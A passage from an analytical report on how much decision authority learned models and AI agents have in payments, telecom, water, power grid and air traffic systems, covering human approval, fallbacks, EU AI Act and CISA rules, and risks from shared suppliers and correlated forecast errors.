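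The table leaves out GridOptions, Surtrac, SCOOT and ACAS X because they contain no learned model. It also leaves out CruxOCM's pipeline software because it has not been shown to use a learned model for control.

### Why some models get more authority

Models tend to have more authority where a single error does little harm. All four payment systems act without a person approving each decision, as do both telecom systems and the French aeration software. In air traffic control, SMART and the Maastricht forecast only inform people, and no transmission operator has publicly confirmed that a learned model switches its lines. A lost sale or a few hours of low oxygen in a tank does far less harm than a collision or a blackout.

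Whether operators can undo an error seems to matter less. A wrongly declined payment and undertreated water in a river are both hard to put right, but operators can tolerate them because each error is small. Boston can easily reverse a change to a traffic light, yet its engineers approve each one, partly because connecting Green Light to the signal system would have taken much longer. Bad advice on Enbridge's pumps would put little at risk except money, but the advice still goes to a person. Operators can accept automation when errors do little harm, but they also need a reason to pay for it.

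The number of decisions is sometimes reason enough to let a system act without human approval. At 9,500 payments a second, Visa would need 95,000 people at work at any moment to give each payment ten seconds of attention. But volume does not explain why RAN Guardian acts without approval, since people could easily approve its three or four changes a day. It also does not explain why a system uses machine learning, since SCOOT makes thousands of decisions an hour with fixed rules.

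Low-risk trials on the live system seem to do more than good simulators to help learned models gain direct control. Power grids and air traffic control have some of the most detailed simulators, where developers can train and test a model without risk, yet they give learned models little direct control. Ant's models scored real card payments for eight weeks before the scores affected any decision, and Veolia's plants could return to threshold control whenever the new system stopped. A live trial also exposes a model to problems that a simulator's designers did not think of, but it is only acceptable where errors do little harm.

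Comparing how quickly the fallback can take over is more useful than noting that one exists, because a bounded closed loop has a fallback by definition. The French plants ran on their fallback of fixed thresholds for 42% of the time after installation. An air traffic controller who had to take over a busy sector from a failed agent would need time to understand the traffic while the aircraft kept moving. An agent that always kept aircraft separated would give the controller some of that time, but Hawk did not manage this in its exam.

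Liability may matter too, but in these cases its effect cannot be separated from that of the size of the possible harm. Card networks have settled who pays for many mistakes, and Mastercard makes issuers liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves. TenneT's operators are responsible for the result of each switching action, and they check one system against another before acting. Isolating the effect of liability would require two similar systems with different rules on who pays, and the table contains no such pair.

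Some sector rules clearly affect how much authority AI systems have. Visa's ban on referrals keeps merchants from phoning the bank about a payment, and EASA's guidance covers only AI that assists people or works with them in a team. General rules on AI in infrastructure cannot explain much of the pattern, because most of the 20 systems were in use before those rules appeared.

Sectors that make similar kinds of decisions may also give AI similar levels of authority. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decision-making in electricity, railways and air traffic, and found that railways and air traffic were the most alike. All four rail and air traffic systems in the table are advisory, whereas the electricity systems range from advisory to at least automatic input.

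### Rules that apply to several sectors

On 3 December 2025, US, Australian and other agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the prevention of physical harm. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. In its summary, NSA (2025) specifies a human in the loop for "critical decisions", which leaves room for automating minor ones.

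The guidance warns more firmly against letting language models make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. None of the language-model systems in the table is known to make such decisions. RAN Guardian comes closest to direct control, but its routine changes mainly affect the quality of mobile service.

CISA recommends that operators who use AI in control set thresholds at which the process returns to a system without AI. It also advises them to check, before adopting AI, whether an established technology would meet their needs. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, and in one the model can read equipment data but not write to the equipment. CISA therefore offers only general principles to operators who use AI in closed-loop control.

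The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start date for these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the technical standards that would help companies show compliance had appeared.

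McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore run an older system outside the Act for years. Suppliers often retrain their models, so how many systems stay exempt will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

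An AI system used in infrastructure is "high-risk" under the Act, and so subject to its stricter obligations, only if it is a safety component, it serves one of the listed sectors, and the organisation using it is an officially designated critical entity. The sectors are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a safety component directly protects infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without it. This condition therefore depends on whether the system protects something, rather than on how much it controls.

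In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but AI that only analyses traffic flow is not. AI that forecasts electricity demand or grid imbalances is not high-risk either. The Commission accepts that an error in an imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability, but it excludes these forecasts because it sees no direct link between the model and the harm.

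Of the 20 systems, only the Manchester agent closely matches a high-risk example, and it ran outside the EU. The draft thus mostly leaves out automatic input, the level at which one forecast can affect many power stations at once. It is also unclear in places. For example, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check, and control room staff could reasonably describe the same tool either way. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, notes that the draft is not binding and that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

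In North America, mandatory security standards known as CIP protect the computers that run the main electricity grid. The standards limit the use of cloud services, which encourages utilities to run language models locally. These limits do not restrict which commands a model may send to equipment.

One of these standards, CIP-010, requires utilities to record the approved configuration of such systems and control any changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier can change how an AI tool behaves without altering that configuration. For example, a supplier might replace the model behind an assistant the day after a utility tests it. The software installed at the utility would stay the same, so its change-control process might never detect that it was using a model its engineers hadn't tested.

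### Two readings of the same cases

Infrastructure arguably already depends significantly on learned models. Forecasts from such models help decide which power stations run for tens of millions of people, and fraud scores influence hundreds of millions of payments a day. CISA notes that the AI built into some industrial devices may need an internet connection to work. An operator could therefore come to rely on a supplier's servers without choosing to. Staff who accept AI advice out of habit add to this dependence. Walton reports that New York's utility regulators have warned of a "growing dependency" on AI.

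On the other reading, people and conventional control still decide most physical actions. A learned model's decision probably changes equipment without approval in only four of the 20 systems: the French aeration software, the two telecom systems and the Manchester trial. Swissgrid's may be a fifth. Protective relays, railway interlockings and the second-by-second control of grid frequency use no learned models. Wilden reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use of AI at utilities. ERCOT says power engineers may hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot understand, especially where reliability is crucial.

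Both readings can be right, because a model can influence many decisions without making any of them. Dependence is different from both influence and authority, and is better measured by what would happen if the model were removed. The French aeration software has a lot of authority, but the plants can run without it at a slightly higher cost. PJM's neural networks have no direct control over power stations, but dispatch cannot work without some forecast of demand. PJM also has pattern-matching programs and experienced staff, so losing the networks would probably make its forecasts worse without stopping dispatch.

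The claim about habitual acceptance has the least support. The reversals in Boston are evidence against it there, but it could still be true elsewhere, because few other operators publish figures on reversals.

### Which failures could spread now

One fault at a shared supplier can already affect many sites, such as the treatment plants that rely on Purecontrol's servers or the banks that use the same card network's fraud score. Local fallbacks help if the supplier's system stops, but not if it produces believable errors that nobody notices.

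Separate suppliers can also make the same error, as MISO's two did in March 2025. Suppose two demand forecasts each have a typical error of 1.8 gigawatts, and the operator uses their average. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is:

1.8 × √((1 + r) / 2)

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the result is about 1.27 gigawatts, an improvement of 29%. If *r* is 0.9, the result is about 1.75 gigawatts, an improvement of only 3%, so the operator has paid for a second forecast that adds almost no protection. Correlated errors could spread through dispatch today because nobody approves each forecast.

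Loss of manual skill is another plausible risk, but none of the cases demonstrates it. An operator who works 200 shifts a year and takes over from the software on 1% of them practises manual control on two shifts a year. Staff at the French plants get far more practice because the learned system is often off. Skill loss would not start a failure but could prolong one, particularly if a shared fault forced many sites into manual operation on the same day.

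Other scenarios assume that a learned model has authority that none is publicly known to have. For example, a model opens breakers across a transmission grid, an agent directs aircraft through a busy sector, or a leak detector shuts down a pipeline by itself. In another scenario, language-model agents at neighbouring grid operators send instructions to power stations and react to each other's actions within seconds.

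Telecom networks are the main exception, because Deutsche Telekom's agent can already change a live network. If several operators gave this authority to agents built on the same model, one mistake could cause the same bad change on all their networks before engineers noticed the pattern.
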